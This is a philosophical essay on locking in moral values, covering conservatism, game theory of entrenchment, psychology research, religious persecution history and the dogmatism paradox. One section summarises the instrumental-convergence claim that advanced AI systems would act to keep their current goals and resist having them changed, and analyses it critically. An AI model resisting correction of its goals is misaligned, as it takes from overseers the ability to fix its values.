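Moral views also differ from statues in that keeping the slightly less just of two moral codes may wrong many people, whereas keeping the slightly less beautiful of two statues wrongs nobody. Suppose one code gives factory workers, but not domestic servants, a right to compensation for injuries at work, and another gives it to both. An injured servant has no reason to be impressed that her employers grew up with the first code and are fond of it. Quigley accepts that people can be attached to unjust laws, and he calls this an indefensible kind of conservatism. He adds that the pain of giving up even a bad attachment matters morally. For example, people who settled in suburbs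 when doing so was perfectly just might later learn that justice or the climate requires a different way of living. They may still have to change, but their attachment is a reason to make the change gently.

Nebel's own version of conservatism covers only things that are worth caring about for their own sake. He notes that things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but that this gives nobody a reason to want them to go well. By this standard, people who wanted to conserve a moral view would first have to show that it deserved to last, and their loyalty to it would not be enough.

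Cohen's idea of accepting things as given counts against lock-in. Quigley reports that Cohen found an attitude of "universal mastery over everything" repugnant. A ruler who fixes the values of everyone who will ever live comes very close to that attitude, because he refuses to accept as given what later people will be like. Quigley also doubts that we should be conservative about our own conservatism. He thinks conservatism is good because it makes people content, so if it stopped doing so, loyalty to it would be no reason to keep it.

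### Keeping a goal in order to achieve it

Another argument for permanence, which doesn't depend on affection for the past, is that an agent that keeps a goal will usually do more to achieve it than one that gives it up. The encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of Gandhi, one of whose goals is never to kill anyone. If someone offered him a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would probably refuse it, because he knows that if he wanted to kill people he would be likely to do it.

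The reasoning is easy to state exactly. Let U be a measure of how well each act satisfies the agent's present goal, and let V be the same for some other goal. Of the acts that will be available later, let a_U be the one that does best by U and a_V the one that does best by V. Then

U(a_U) ≥ U(a_V),

because by definition no available act does better by U than a_U. If the agent judges by U, then, keeping its goal will never seem worse than exchanging it for V. But V(a_V) ≥ V(a_U) is true for exactly the same reason. A contract killer who is offered a pill that would make him a pacifist can reason just as Gandhi did and refuse it. Both men have the same reason to stay as they are, though one of them plainly ought to change.

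Computer scientists have applied this argument to AI, and it does not require the AI's original goal to be good. Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* includes the preservation of goals among them. A system with altered goals would probably pursue different ends, which is undesirable by its current goals, so it will act to keep those goals. Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion in 2009 about a theoretical machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change would be useful. *Instrumental convergence* quotes him as concluding that the machine could rewrite its goal only if it first proved that the new goal was useful by the standard of the present one.

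The argument can fail even for a perfectly consistent agent. The inequality assumes that changing the agent's goals affects only its own later choices, which is false if other people respond to those goals. For example, a government that will meet any demand to free hostages gives kidnappers a reason to take more of them. If the government made itself care less about hostages, and kidnappers knew this, they might take fewer. Its present concern for hostages would then give it a reason to weaken that concern.

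The argument also depends on which goal the agent is trying to preserve. Someone who wants to eat whatever is healthiest will switch from butter to fish if the evidence changes, without changing her underlying goal. Similarly, a pacifist might want above all to do what is right and have concluded that killing is always wrong. The argument gives her a reason to go on wanting to do what is right, but no reason to remain a pacifist if she discovers that she was mistaken. Many people hold at least some of their moral views this way. *Instrumental convergence* notes that people often seem happy to let their final values drift, and that their goals may be inconsistent or unknown to them.

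The example of Gandhi is persuasive partly because it involves a pill. Suppose a friend instead offers him an argument that he expects will convince him killing is sometimes right. If his final goal is never to kill, he has as much reason to avoid the argument as to avoid the pill. But refusing to listen seems much less admirable. We approve when he refuses the pill because it would change him without giving him a reason to change.

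Some changes in ordinary life are like the pill. A woman who moves to a city where people sleep in doorways may find after five years that the sight no longer upsets her, although she has learned nothing that justifies the change. She would have been right to guard against this, for instance by volunteering at a shelter, but she would have had much less reason to avoid every book that might change her mind about poverty.

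Gandhi also controls only his own mind when he refuses the pill, and even then one can ask what right a person has to bind their later self. Locking in a moral view would be more like putting a drug in the world's drinking water to make everyone a pacifist for ever. Serving Gandhi's goal is not enough to justify doing that to other people.

### Fear of decline and of rivals

People who think well of their society often expect any change to make it worse. In Plato's *Laws*, an unnamed Athenian who is planning a new city in Crete argues that changing anything that isn't bad is extremely dangerous. Part of his evidence is that people who change their diet fall ill until their bodies get used to it, and he thinks minds react to change in the same way. He even wants to stop children from inventing new games, because children who play differently will grow into different adults and want different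 laws. He thinks people are most reluctant to change their laws when nobody remembers or has heard of a time when the laws were different, and that a legislator should try to bring this about.

The Athenian admires Egypt, where, he claims, the authorities long ago displayed approved artistic forms in the temples and forbade artists to depart from them. As a result, he says, paintings and carvings made there ten thousand years ago are neither better nor worse than new ones. But he allows his own officials ten years to improve the rules for festivals by trial and error. After that, they may change the rules only if every official, the whole people and all the oracles agree.

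His exception for what is bad is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use this argument for permanence. Someone has to decide what is bad before the rest of the laws become fixed, and will probably get some of it wrong. Plato's imaginary city has slaves, so making its laws permanent would have made slavery permanent too. The comparison with diet also supports changing slowly better than it supports never changing, since people do get used to new food and are sometimes healthier for it.

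MacAskill thinks fear of rivals can make it seem reckless to leave values open. People can have this fear without such confidence in their own laws. A liberal may think her society deeply flawed and still be certain that a fascist one would be far worse. MacAskill cites sixteenth-century England, where Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Within a few years Elizabeth I was executing Catholics, and she outlawed the Mass. Each side could point to what the other had done, or might do, as a reason to use power while it had it.

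Suppose two sides in a divided society must each decide whether to leave the future open or try to entrench their own values. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is from one side's point of view, and the other side's situation is the same.

| | The other side leaves things open | The other side tries to entrench |
|---|---|---|
| Your side leaves things open | 8 | 0 |
| Your side tries to entrench | 6 | 3 |

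Suppose two sides with different values both want the future to stay open, because each expects to do better by persuasion and trade than by ruling over resentful opponents. If both leave it open, each gets 8. If only one tries to entrench its values, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. If both try, each gets 3. A side that thinks the other will try to entrench with probability p can therefore expect 8(1 − p) from leaving things open and 6 − 3p from trying to entrench, so trying to entrench is the better choice once p is above 0.4. The other side makes the same calculation, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. Both may then try to entrench and get 3 instead of 8, although each wanted only to be left alone.

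This is a real reason to stop the other side from locking in its values, but doing so doesn't always require locking in your own. The means of permanent control are also dangerous because whoever holds them can use them. If a liberal government built a system of total surveillance to keep fascists out, and fascists took power anyway, they would already have much of what they needed to stay there.

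An agreement that each side can check and enforce would be safer. In the example, if inspections convinced each side that the other had only a 10 percent chance of cheating, leaving things open would be worth 7.2 and trying to entrench 5.7, so neither would have a reason to try to entrench first. Reassurance wouldn't be enough if either side would rather rule alone than share an open future. If successful entrenchment were worth 10 instead of 6, trying would be the better choice whatever the other side did. A penalty of more than 3 for any attempt would make leaving things open the better choice again.

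The AGI-enforced treaties that MacAskill has in mind would be agreements of this kind. Each country would need to verify that all the AI systems and robots in both countries' armies and police forces were designed to uphold the treaty. This would depend on future methods for understanding what goes on inside an AI system. He thinks some such treaties would appeal to both countries because they would avoid war and economic conflict.

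Some rivals would still refuse to compromise. If a movement believes that every generation raised outside the true faith is lost, it may value an open future at 2 instead of 8, and would then prefer even a struggle with heavy losses. A much stronger side may also see little to gain from compromise. According to MacAskill, the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

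Even a successful treaty entrenches its own terms. MacAskill notes that such treaties need not last indefinitely, and a temporary one would leave later people freer to choose for themselves. But if both sides know when it will expire, each has a reason to prepare for that date.

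## Psychological and historical causes of the wish for permanence

A woman might say that her country's constitution should never change because it protects everyone's freedom. That is her reason for the belief, but the cause might be that her teachers praised the constitution every morning for ten years. The reason and the cause could be the same if she had formed the belief by studying what the constitution does. When they differ, the cause can explain why permanence appeals to her without settling whether she is right.

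The psychological research on the wish for permanence is indirect. It concerns how people expect opinions to change, how much they expect to change, what they think makes someone the same person, and how they treat moral disagreement. None of the researchers asked participants whether they would like to make their values permanent, so any conclusion about lock-in is an interpretation of the findings.

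### Expecting other people to come round

People commonly assume that others will eventually come to share their opinions. *Belief in a Favorable Future* (Rogers, Moore and Norton, 2017) illustrates this assumption with two books, one from 2006 about the Republicans' plan to dominate the twenty-first century and one from 2009 explaining how the Democrats would rule the next generation.

They first asked 254 Americans for their views on nine topics, ranging from abortion to soft drinks, and for predictions about how public opinion would move. On every topic, people tended to predict movement towards their own side. Among those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91 percent thought most Americans would lean that way in twenty years, compared with 47 percent of those who wanted it to be harder to get.

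Expecting others to come to share your view is different from thinking that most people already do. In a second study, with 602 participants, supporters of Donald Trump guessed that 49 percent of the participants supported him and that 57 percent would do so a year later. His opponents guessed 37 percent, falling to 29 percent. The same bias appeared when participants could earn money by forecasting accurately. In a third study, covering more than 700 people in four countries, 62 percent expected their own political position to be the most common one in twenty years, compared with about 33 percent if they had guessed at random. The pattern was clear in China, Japan and the United Kingdom but not statistically significant in the Netherlands.

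The fourth study bears most closely on morality, although it was about mobile phones. Rogers and colleagues asked some of their 277 participants to write down why a sensible person might prefer the operating system they liked, and asked the rest why a sensible person might prefer the other one. The first group rated their preference as more objective, and 85 percent of them expected their system to be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70 percent of the second group. If moral opinions work in the same way, people who think their moral view is objectively true should be especially confident that later generations will accept it. But the second group may have been less confident simply because they had just been thinking about the case for the other system.

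This confidence may make people less willing to act. In 2014 the researchers helped the Democratic Governors Association send fundraising emails to 660,542 addresses. Half the emails cited a poll showing the Democratic candidate for governor of Florida ahead, and half cited one showing him behind. The emails that showed him ahead brought in 145 donations and the others 196, so the good news reduced the number of donations by about a quarter. This is reasonable evidence that people do less when they expect to win, but weaker evidence that they do less when they expect others to change their minds, because the emails described a poll a few months before an election and did not mention any trend in opinion.

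### Expecting one's own values to stay the same

People also seem to expect little change in themselves. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much they had changed over the past ten years or expected to change over the next ten. For the part on values, they recruited 2,717 adults, 82 percent of them women, through the website of a French television programme. These participants rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success, then rated them again as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later.

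The researchers compared, for example, how much 30-year-olds expected to change over the next decade with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing over the previous one. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The standardised effect was 0.46 for values and 0.14 for personality. The effect for values was smaller among older people but still 0.34 in the oldest group.

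Quoidbach and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Most people think their values are admirable, so they may be reluctant to imagine losing them. Imagining a change is also harder than remembering one, and people may mistake this difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely.

Critics doubted that the illusion existed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the researchers never followed anyone to see how much they changed, so the people looking back may have exaggerated how different they used to be. The researchers tried to check this for personality, but not for values. They compared their personality results with a separate study that had tested the same Americans twice, about ten years apart, although that study used a different questionnaire.

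The Psychological Statistics blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains a subtler problem that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed. Suppose a man rates the importance of security at 4. He expects this to change by 2 points over the next decade, but he has no idea in which direction. His best guess for his future rating is 4, halfway between 2 and 6, so he seems to predict no change. Ten years later he will remember a change of 2. In symbols, if X is the change, the predictions measure |E(X)| and the memories measure |X|, whose average is E|X|. |E(X)| can never be larger than E|X|, and it is smaller whenever people are unsure which way they will change. The gap can therefore appear even if nobody is under any illusion. According to the post, readers of Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data sets that allowed it and found that the effect largely disappeared.

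One way round this problem is to ask people how much their values will change, without asking what the change will be. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (Guo and Spina, 2019) reports the answers of 82 British students and 135 Chinese students in Macau. On a scale from 1 to 7, the British students rated the change in their values at 5.1 for the past decade and 3.8 for the next, a large difference (Cohen's d = 0.98). The Chinese students gave 4.7 for both. When the students rated ten separate values, the British again showed a gap (d = 0.72) and the Chinese did not. Guo and Spina attribute the contrast to Chinese participants' tendency to see past events as closer to the present.

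So the asymmetry can survive Ellenberg's objection, but it may be neither universal nor a mistake. The British students were 22 on average, and people probably change more between 12 and 22 than between 22 and 32. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* makes a similar point about personality. Adults under 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted but expected no further change. At least for openness, this matches what researchers find when they measure the trait across life.

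The best test is to record people's predictions and compare them with what happens. *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) used data on 2,390 Americans who predicted how satisfied with life they would be in ten years and rated their satisfaction again nine years later. On a scale from 0 to 10, they predicted an average change of 0.82 points, up or down, and the actual average was 0.97. This supports the illusion, but only 36 percent of them expected too little change, while 38 percent were accurate and 26 percent expected too much.

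More recent work suggests that people do underrate some kinds of change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants thought the main personality traits change less than almost anything else on the list. In data from eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people, these traits changed about as much as characteristics such as income and self-esteem, and often more.

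Life satisfaction and personality are not values, though, and people may predict changes in some of these better than in others. The evidence makes it fairly likely that many Western adults expect their values to change less in future than they remember them changing in the past, but it does not establish that they are wrong to expect this.

### Moral identity and moral conviction

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), the psychologists Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols report five experiments in which people judged that changes in moral traits would do more to make someone a different person than changes in any other mental faculty. They used cases such as a pill that permanently alters one feature of a person's mind, like memory, eyesight or honesty. Some kinds of memory also mattered a good deal, while perception mattered little.

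If people think the same way about themselves, losing their moral values might seem to them like a kind of death. But they do not treat all moral change as a loss. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported in 2014 that people associate improvements in someone's character, but not declines, with that person's true self. According to *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025), a registered replication and extension of two of the 2014 studies, the original finding was that people see behaviour as a better reflection of the true self when it fits moral values.

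People use their present values to decide what counts as an improvement. A devout father whose daughter leaves the faith may feel he has lost her, while she feels she has finally become herself. Heng (2024) argues in *Moral change* that when people consider a new moral view, they often consult their most central values to decide whether to endorse it. A change that fits those values can seem like growth, but people have no remaining values with which to endorse a change in the central values themselves. That might be why someone can be relaxed about revising her opinions on divorce or taxation but horrified at the thought of her descendants no longer caring about kindness.

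Moral conviction is the feeling that an issue is a matter of right and wrong, not just preference. In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis found that people with stronger moral convictions about an issue wanted more distance from those who disagreed. Groups discussing such issues also had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling them. These effects did not simply reflect how extreme people's opinions were or how important they thought the issue was.

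Moral conviction can also affect how people judge procedures. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen studied American reactions to the case of Elián González, a Cuban boy whom federal agents seized from his relatives in Miami in 2000 so that he could return to his father. People who had felt strongly that one outcome was morally required judged the fairness of what happened mainly by whether they got that outcome, and much less by how fair they had thought the authorities' procedures were beforehand. This suggests that a fair vote may do little to reconcile people to what they see as a moral disaster, though it does not show that the people studied were wrong to care about the result.

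### How these tendencies might combine

Someone who expects everyone to adopt her view eventually has little need to force it on anyone. A campaigner against factory farming who is sure that everyone will be vegetarian by 2200 can wait. This may be one reason most people with strong moral opinions don't seem to spend much time thinking about how to entrench them. But the same confidence could make lock-in seem harmless, because if later generations would agree with her anyway, making her view permanent appears to take nothing away from them.

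Expecting one's own values to stay the same could also contribute to the wish for permanence. A person who can't imagine changing her mind will see little point in keeping the option to do so.

These tendencies probably favour lock-in most when someone has strong moral convictions and no longer expects to persuade people. Answers to the abortion question suggest how this could happen. Nearly half of those who wanted access to be harder thought that opinion would move against them, so people's usual confidence that others will come to agree with them has limits. A religious community whose children are leaving may be in the same position. Its members see the departures as a loss of what matters most about their children, and they can no longer believe that things will go their way in time.

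The wish for permanence may also depend on whether people expect policy to follow public opinion. When Rogers and colleagues asked 208 people about marijuana and same-sex marriage, 96 percent of those who expected public opinion to move their way also expected the law to do so. For surveillance and military spending, which participants thought less responsive to the public, the figure was 57 percent. So even people who expect others to come to share their values might want to entrench them if they think an unaccountable government or a powerful rival will decide the outcome.

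In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson guesses that many people who want a central power to limit competition between values believe they already know which values are best, and fear that those values would lose. This is speculation about motives, but it fits the idea that people turn to control when they lose confidence in persuasion.

### Why entrenching views tend to survive

The wish for permanence might be common even if human psychology did nothing to encourage it. Some moral views lead their adherents to suppress rivals and control who teaches the next generation. Adherents of views that do not encourage this are more likely to die out or convert, so after many centuries a larger share of the surviving views will be ones that do. Hanson quotes MacAskill's version of this argument, in which cultural evolution produces a world increasingly full of "cultures with traits that encourage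 and enable entrenchment".

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 100 communities each have their own moral view. In 20 of them, people suppress rival views, and each community has a 10 percent chance of losing its view each century. In the other 80, people tolerate rivals, and the chance is 30 percent. After ten centuries, about 7 of the 20 suppressing views will survive (20 × 0.9¹⁰) and about 2 of the 80 tolerant ones (80 × 0.7¹⁰). Suppressing views will have gone from a fifth of the total to about three quarters, although nobody was persuaded that suppression was good and the truth of the views made no difference.

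MacAskill uses the Albigensian Crusade against the Cathars as his example of a view that disappeared because its opponents destroyed it. His figure of 200,000 Cathar deaths needs qualifying, because nobody counted the dead and many of the victims were Catholics. After the massacre at Béziers in 1209, the pope's legate reported that the crusaders had killed nearly 20,000 people there, regardless of rank, age or sex, but modern historians generally think that number is too high. Some historians, including R. I. Moore and Mark Pegg, doubt that an organised Cathar church existed.

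His claim that Catharism had disappeared by 1350 is more secure, but the war was only part of the cause. When it ended in 1229, dissenters still lived across the region. From the 1230s, papal inquisitors questioned whole villages and kept written records, which they used to track down preachers and the families who sheltered them. In 1321 the authorities burned Guillaume Bélibaste, the last known Cathar preacher in Languedoc. The inquisitors were able to stop one generation of preachers from training another, which the crusaders had been unable to do.

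English governments tried to control by law which religious beliefs passed to the next generation. Parliament passed Acts of Uniformity in 1549, 1552, 1559 and 1662, each requiring churches to use an official prayer book. The act of 1559 also fined people a shilling for missing church. The act of 1662 required clergy, university fellows and schoolmasters to conform, so it covered most of the people who would shape the beliefs of the young. About 2,000 ministers lost their posts between 1660 and 1662.

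The acts had mixed results. Mary I's parliament repealed the first two in 1553, but her attempt to restore Catholicism ended when she died childless after five years on the throne. Elizabeth I reigned for forty-four years, long enough for most people to have grown up with her church. If the sisters had swapped lifespans, England might well have stayed Catholic, but that would not have been evidence about which church was right. The act of 1662 did not eliminate dissent either. In 1689 Parliament allowed most Protestant dissenters to worship openly, and in 1791 it extended this permission to Catholics.

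Suppression makes a view more likely to survive but doesn't guarantee it, and it has drawbacks that the invented example leaves out. Persecution makes enemies, and people who cannot change their rules may cope badly when circumstances change. MacAskill lists other ways for a culture to spread, including attracting immigrants, having more children and doing well in new environments. A tolerant society may be better at some of these. Selection therefore gives us reason to expect many, but not all, surviving views to favour entrenchment.

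Technology could strengthen the effect. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill cites Max Planck's idea that science advances as younger scientists replace those who die, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. If people could choose the values of their children, or of the AI systems that succeed them, they could remove this source of change. He also imagines communities that press their members to make themselves permanently unable to accept views the community finds abhorrent. Such communities would lose fewer members to rival views, so selection could favour the practice whether or not their own views were good.

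### Whether these causes count against permanence

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining where the belief came from. Suppose a man feels certain that his tradition must never end, and then learns that he would have felt just as certain about any of a dozen rival traditions if he had grown up in it. His certainty is therefore no evidence that his tradition deserves to last.

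The selection explanation also weakens a familiar defence of old values, that they have stood the test of time. A value's survival is good evidence for it if people were free to abandon it and kept it because it worked, but much worse evidence if the authorities burned the people who disagreed. By 1350 Catholic teaching had outlasted Catharism in Languedoc, but a false teaching backed by the same armies and inquisitors would probably have done so too.

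These findings don't refute the arguments for permanence. Someone could accept every finding and still think that the premises of the argument from ranking possible futures are true. To refute that argument, a critic has to show that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow. The causes of the wish for permanence matter to the argument only where a premise rests on a feeling of certainty, as the assumption that one's own view is not mistaken often does.

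Debunking also works against people who want to leave the future open. They have usually grown up in societies that praise open-mindedness, and many may expect their own views to win if the future is left open. A liberal who is happy to let later generations decide might feel differently if she became convinced they would choose theocracy. If she then wanted to take the choice away, her earlier support for openness must have depended at least partly on expecting her views to win.

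## The argument that a true moral view should be made permanent

A woman who wants her moral view to last for ever can admit that her upbringing explains why she wants this, and then add that the view is also true. If it is, people who later give it up will be making a mistake, and she would like to prevent that. Her argument has four premises:

1. Her moral view, M, is true.
2. Any future departure from M would be an error.
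3. People should prevent serious moral errors.
4. Locking in M would prevent such errors at an acceptable cost.

The argument concludes that people should lock in M. Unlike the argument from ranking possible futures, this one can't be sound for the fascist, the communist and the liberal alike, because at most one of them has a true view.

A moral realist can assert the first premise without qualification. An anti-realist can say that M is what she would value if she were wise and well informed. But then she has less reason to accept the second premise, because later people with different attitudes might depart from M without being mistaken.

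A realist still has to know that M is true. Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book, says we are inclined to think our moral views are right, although the slave trade shows how mistaken people can be. Such mistakes are a reason to be cautious about moral confidence in general, but a much weaker reason to doubt a claim we have far better arguments for than slave owners had for theirs, such as the claim that slavery is wrong.

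But a moral view contains many claims, and someone who locks it in has to be right about all of them. If M consists of 50 independent claims, each 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is only about 60 percent. Setting that risk aside, we can ask whether the argument would work for people who knew that M was true.

Even for them, the second premise is too broad. Later people can depart from M by denying it or by adding to it. If M correctly forbids torturing people but doesn't cover animals, someone who extends the ban to animals has changed M without making an error. The premise holds only for changes that contradict M, so a lock-in that blocked additions too would prevent improvements as well as mistakes.

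### Ignoring evidence against what one knows

If M is true, any argument that persuades people to reject it must contain a flaw somewhere. It seems to follow that people who know M is true can safely ignore every argument against it. The philosopher Saul Kripke noticed that similar reasoning applies to anything a person knows, and the result is called the dogmatism paradox. According to Beddor's *The Toxin and the Dogmatist* (2019), Kripke first presented it in a lecture in Cambridge in 1972, though he did not publish a version until 2011. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes his argument in full. In outline:

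- You know some claim p.
- If p is true, any evidence against it is misleading, because it leads to a false conclusion. So you know that any evidence against p is misleading.
- All that matters to you here is to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
- If you know that doing something would lead to the result you want to avoid, you should resolve now not to do it.
- So you should resolve now not to let any evidence against p influence you.

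Hardly anyone thinks this is a reasonable attitude to everything we know, although Kripke later added that it is sometimes rational. If we replace p with M, the conclusion comes close to recommending lock-in.

The best-known answer is in Gilbert Harman's *Thought* (1973). A library detective sees Tom, whom he knows well, hide a book under his coat and walk out with it. Tom's mother later testifies that Tom was thousands of miles away and has an identical twin. She is lying, but if the detective heard what she said and not that it was a lie, he would no longer be justified in believing that Tom was the thief. He would then no longer know that Tom did it, so he would have no grounds for calling her testimony misleading. Harman concludes that knowing something now does not entitle anyone to disregard later evidence, because that evidence can change what they know.

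Suppose people today know that a moral view, M, is true, and in 500 years a philosopher produces an argument against it that nobody can answer. Even if the argument contains a subtle mistake, people who have studied it may no longer know that M is true. They would then have no right to dismiss the argument. If their ancestors had locked in M by making them unable to doubt it, they would dismiss the argument anyway and be right only by luck.

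A lock-in could also work by keeping the argument from them, and Harman's theory gives a stranger result in that case. He imagines Jill, who reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. Everyone else has heard a false denial on television. Harman thinks Jill doesn't know that the leader is dead, because she lacks evidence that everyone else has. But he thinks she would know if a saboteur had cut the wire to the transmitter, so that nobody outside the studio heard the denial. By the same reasoning, a government might destroy some people's knowledge of M by hiding an argument against it only from them, but might preserve that knowledge by hiding the argument from everyone. So Harman's answer cannot be a complete case against suppressing evidence.

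It also overlooks that the people who lock in M act before the troublesome argument appears, while they still know M. Kripke made this point in reply to Harman, stressing that his own argument concerned a resolution made in advance. Bernhard Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, asks why, on Harman's account, you shouldn't take a pill now that would stop you from ever changing your mind about p, or avoid everyone who disagrees with you. A lock-in would impose such precautions on everyone.

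Philosophers disagree about whether such precautions are always irrational. Baumann (2013), in *Knowledge And Dogmatism*, denies that knowledge ever entitles anyone to ignore evidence. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* defends the opposite position. It argues that an airport guard who already knows a passenger is carrying nothing dangerous has no need to screen him, and that insisting on it would be following a rule for its own sake. Likewise, someone who already has a true belief gains nothing, with respect to that belief, by examining evidence against it.

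This defence is narrower than a supporter of lock-in needs. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* considers a person whose only concern is being right about a single claim, and it concedes that dogmatism is often a bad general strategy because many of our beliefs are false. It also distinguishes what a person should do given all the facts from what she should do given what she knows. Given all the facts, a sick woman should drink from a cup that happens to contain a cure, but this doesn't help her if she has no idea what is in it. Likewise, "lock in M if M is true" may be correct advice that people cannot reliably follow, since those who merely think they know M will act on it too.

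Salow's own answer is that the dogmatist is not confident enough, at least in cases like the following. Suppose you read in the *Times* that Arsenal beat Chelsea last night. You would stop believing it if the *Guardian* reported a defeat, but if you trust the *Times* report, you expect the *Guardian* to report a win too, so you have no reason to avoid reading it. Similarly, a person who was confident in M for good reasons would expect careful inquiry to support it, and would see no need to protect M from such inquiry.

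Sometimes, though, you can reasonably believe something while admitting that new evidence might change your mind. Salow's example is a suitcase that feels as if it weighs about 15 kilograms, so you believe it weighs between 12 and 18. A machine can show whether it weighs more than 17.5. If the answer is no, you will keep believing it weighs less than 18, and if the answer is yes, you will have to give that belief up. Since you think the belief is true, using the machine apparently cannot help and might do harm.

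The mistake is to judge the second result by what you believe now. The machine changes your mind only if the suitcase weighs more than 17.5 kilograms, and in that case your estimate was so far off that the true weight could well be over 18. You then have no reason to think that keeping your belief would be better. Salow concludes that when two options might turn out equally well, you should ask which would be better if they don't.

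Locking in a moral view M makes a difference only if free people would otherwise have rejected it. If they would have rejected it after finding strong evidence against it, there is a good chance that M is wrong. M's adherents cannot assume that M is true even in that case just because they believe it now.

This answer is limited in an important way, because Salow assumes that you will respond rationally to whatever you learn. He allows that avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic if you won't. A defender of lock-in can say that she fears value drift caused by propaganda or bribery. That is a reason to protect people's ability to reason about M, but not to stop them from changing their minds. The case is harder when she expects people to go wrong while reasoning freely, and then she has to explain why she trusts her own reasoning more than theirs.

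### Whether every sect could make the same argument

The third premise, that people should prevent serious moral errors, seems obvious when it means preventing practices such as slavery. Preventing people from believing that slavery is acceptable is a different aim. A society can forbid slavery and punish anyone who attempts it while still letting people publish arguments in its favour. Locking in a moral view means controlling what people believe and care about, so defenders of lock-in need a stronger premise than most people accept.

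Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in North Africa, gave the classic defence of that stronger premise. His opponents were the Donatists, Christians who had broken away from the Catholic church in the fourth century in a dispute over clergy accused of betraying the faith under persecution. At first Augustine wanted to win them back by argument alone. In a letter to the bishop Vincentius in about 408, he explained that he had changed his mind after seeing imperial laws bring whole towns, including his own, back to the Catholic church. He thought that fear had freed people from habit and made them consider a truth they had ignored, and that many were now grateful. He cited in support a parable in Luke's gospel, in which a host tells his servant to compel people to come to a feast.

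In a letter of about 417 to an official called Boniface, Augustine wrote that persecution is unjust when the wicked inflict it on the church and just when the church inflicts it on the wicked. He opposed executing Donatists, but he was willing to use fines and exile because he believed the alternative for them was damnation. If he was right, a fine harmed them far less than being left alone would have.

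Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant exiled in Rotterdam, replied in his *Philosophical Commentary* on the words of the parable (1686–88). Louis XIV had recently outlawed Protestant worship in France, and Bayle's brother had died in prison there. Bayle argued that if God had commanded the true church to compel unbelievers, every sect that sincerely believed it was the true church would feel bound to obey. Catholics and Protestants would persecute each other wherever they had the power, and each would accuse the other of misusing a right that belonged only to the true church. He added that an emperor of China who learned that Christian missionaries held this doctrine would have good reason to expel them before they gained enough power to act on it. Neighbours of a movement that plans to make its view permanent have the same reason to stop it.

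John Locke described the same symmetry in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), writing that "every church is orthodox to itself". He imagined two rival Christian churches in Constantinople, each claiming authority over the other because it was the true one, and thought no judge on earth could settle which was right. He added that even if this were clear, the true church would have no right to destroy the other, so part of his case for toleration does not depend on uncertainty about which church is true.

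A good reply to Bayle is that someone with true beliefs and someone with false ones are not in the same position merely because they say the same things. A doctor and a quack may be equally sure of their diagnoses, and both may say that patients should take the medicine that works, but only the doctor's patients will get better. Bayle has shown that false churches would also appeal to the principle that those who have the truth may compel others, but they would be misapplying it, and that doesn't make the principle false.

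This reply is correct, but it makes the principle less useful as a guide to action. Suppose ten movements are each certain of their own view, only one is right, and each is equally likely to gain the power to lock in its view. If they all follow the rule "lock in the truth", a false view will become permanent nine times out of ten. Someone who wants the truth to prevail should not want people to accept that rule unless holding the truth makes a movement much more likely to win power. Holding the truth sometimes helps, since people with false beliefs about farming or medicine tend to do badly, but false beliefs about the afterlife don't make a movement lose battles.

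### Coercion and grounds that others can assess

A believer may answer that she is not responsible for what other movements do, and that her own view is true. Thomas Nagel (1987), in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, tries to explain why she is still not entitled to force it on people. He considers a Catholic thinking about restricting Protestant worship. The Catholic could describe this as saving people from damnation, as promoting the true faith or as promoting the Catholic faith. He could also describe it as stopping Protestants from practising their religion, or as stopping them from doing something they want to do.

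Nagel prefers to describe the treatment as stopping people from practising their religion. Both sides can accept that description as accurate, and both can see why someone would object to such treatment. But the Catholic, asked how he would like being stopped from practising his religion, might answer, "That depends on whether it's the true religion or not." This is Augustine's distinction between just and unjust persecution. If it is a fair answer, the two sides have no common standard for judging what they do to each other.

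Nagel thinks it is illegitimate to appeal to the truth of one's view when political power is at stake. To the believer, believing something and believing that it is true are the same, but from the outside, a person's believing something is very different from its being true. If a Catholic cannot show other people this difference without assuming his own faith, his appeal to the truth amounts to an appeal to his belief. None of us would let others restrict our liberty merely because they believed we ought to live differently.

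He argues that coercion needs more justification than belief does, especially when people cannot escape the institutions that coerce them. This doesn't require the Catholic to doubt his faith. He proposes two conditions for justifying coercion. You must be prepared to submit your reasons to other people's criticism, and to find through shared evidence and argument that you are wrong. You must also expect that, if those who disagree are mistaken, their mistake has an explanation, such as missing evidence or a faulty inference, beyond the fact that they don't share your belief. Personal revelation fails the first condition because telling someone about a revelation doesn't give them what you have, whereas showing them your evidence would.

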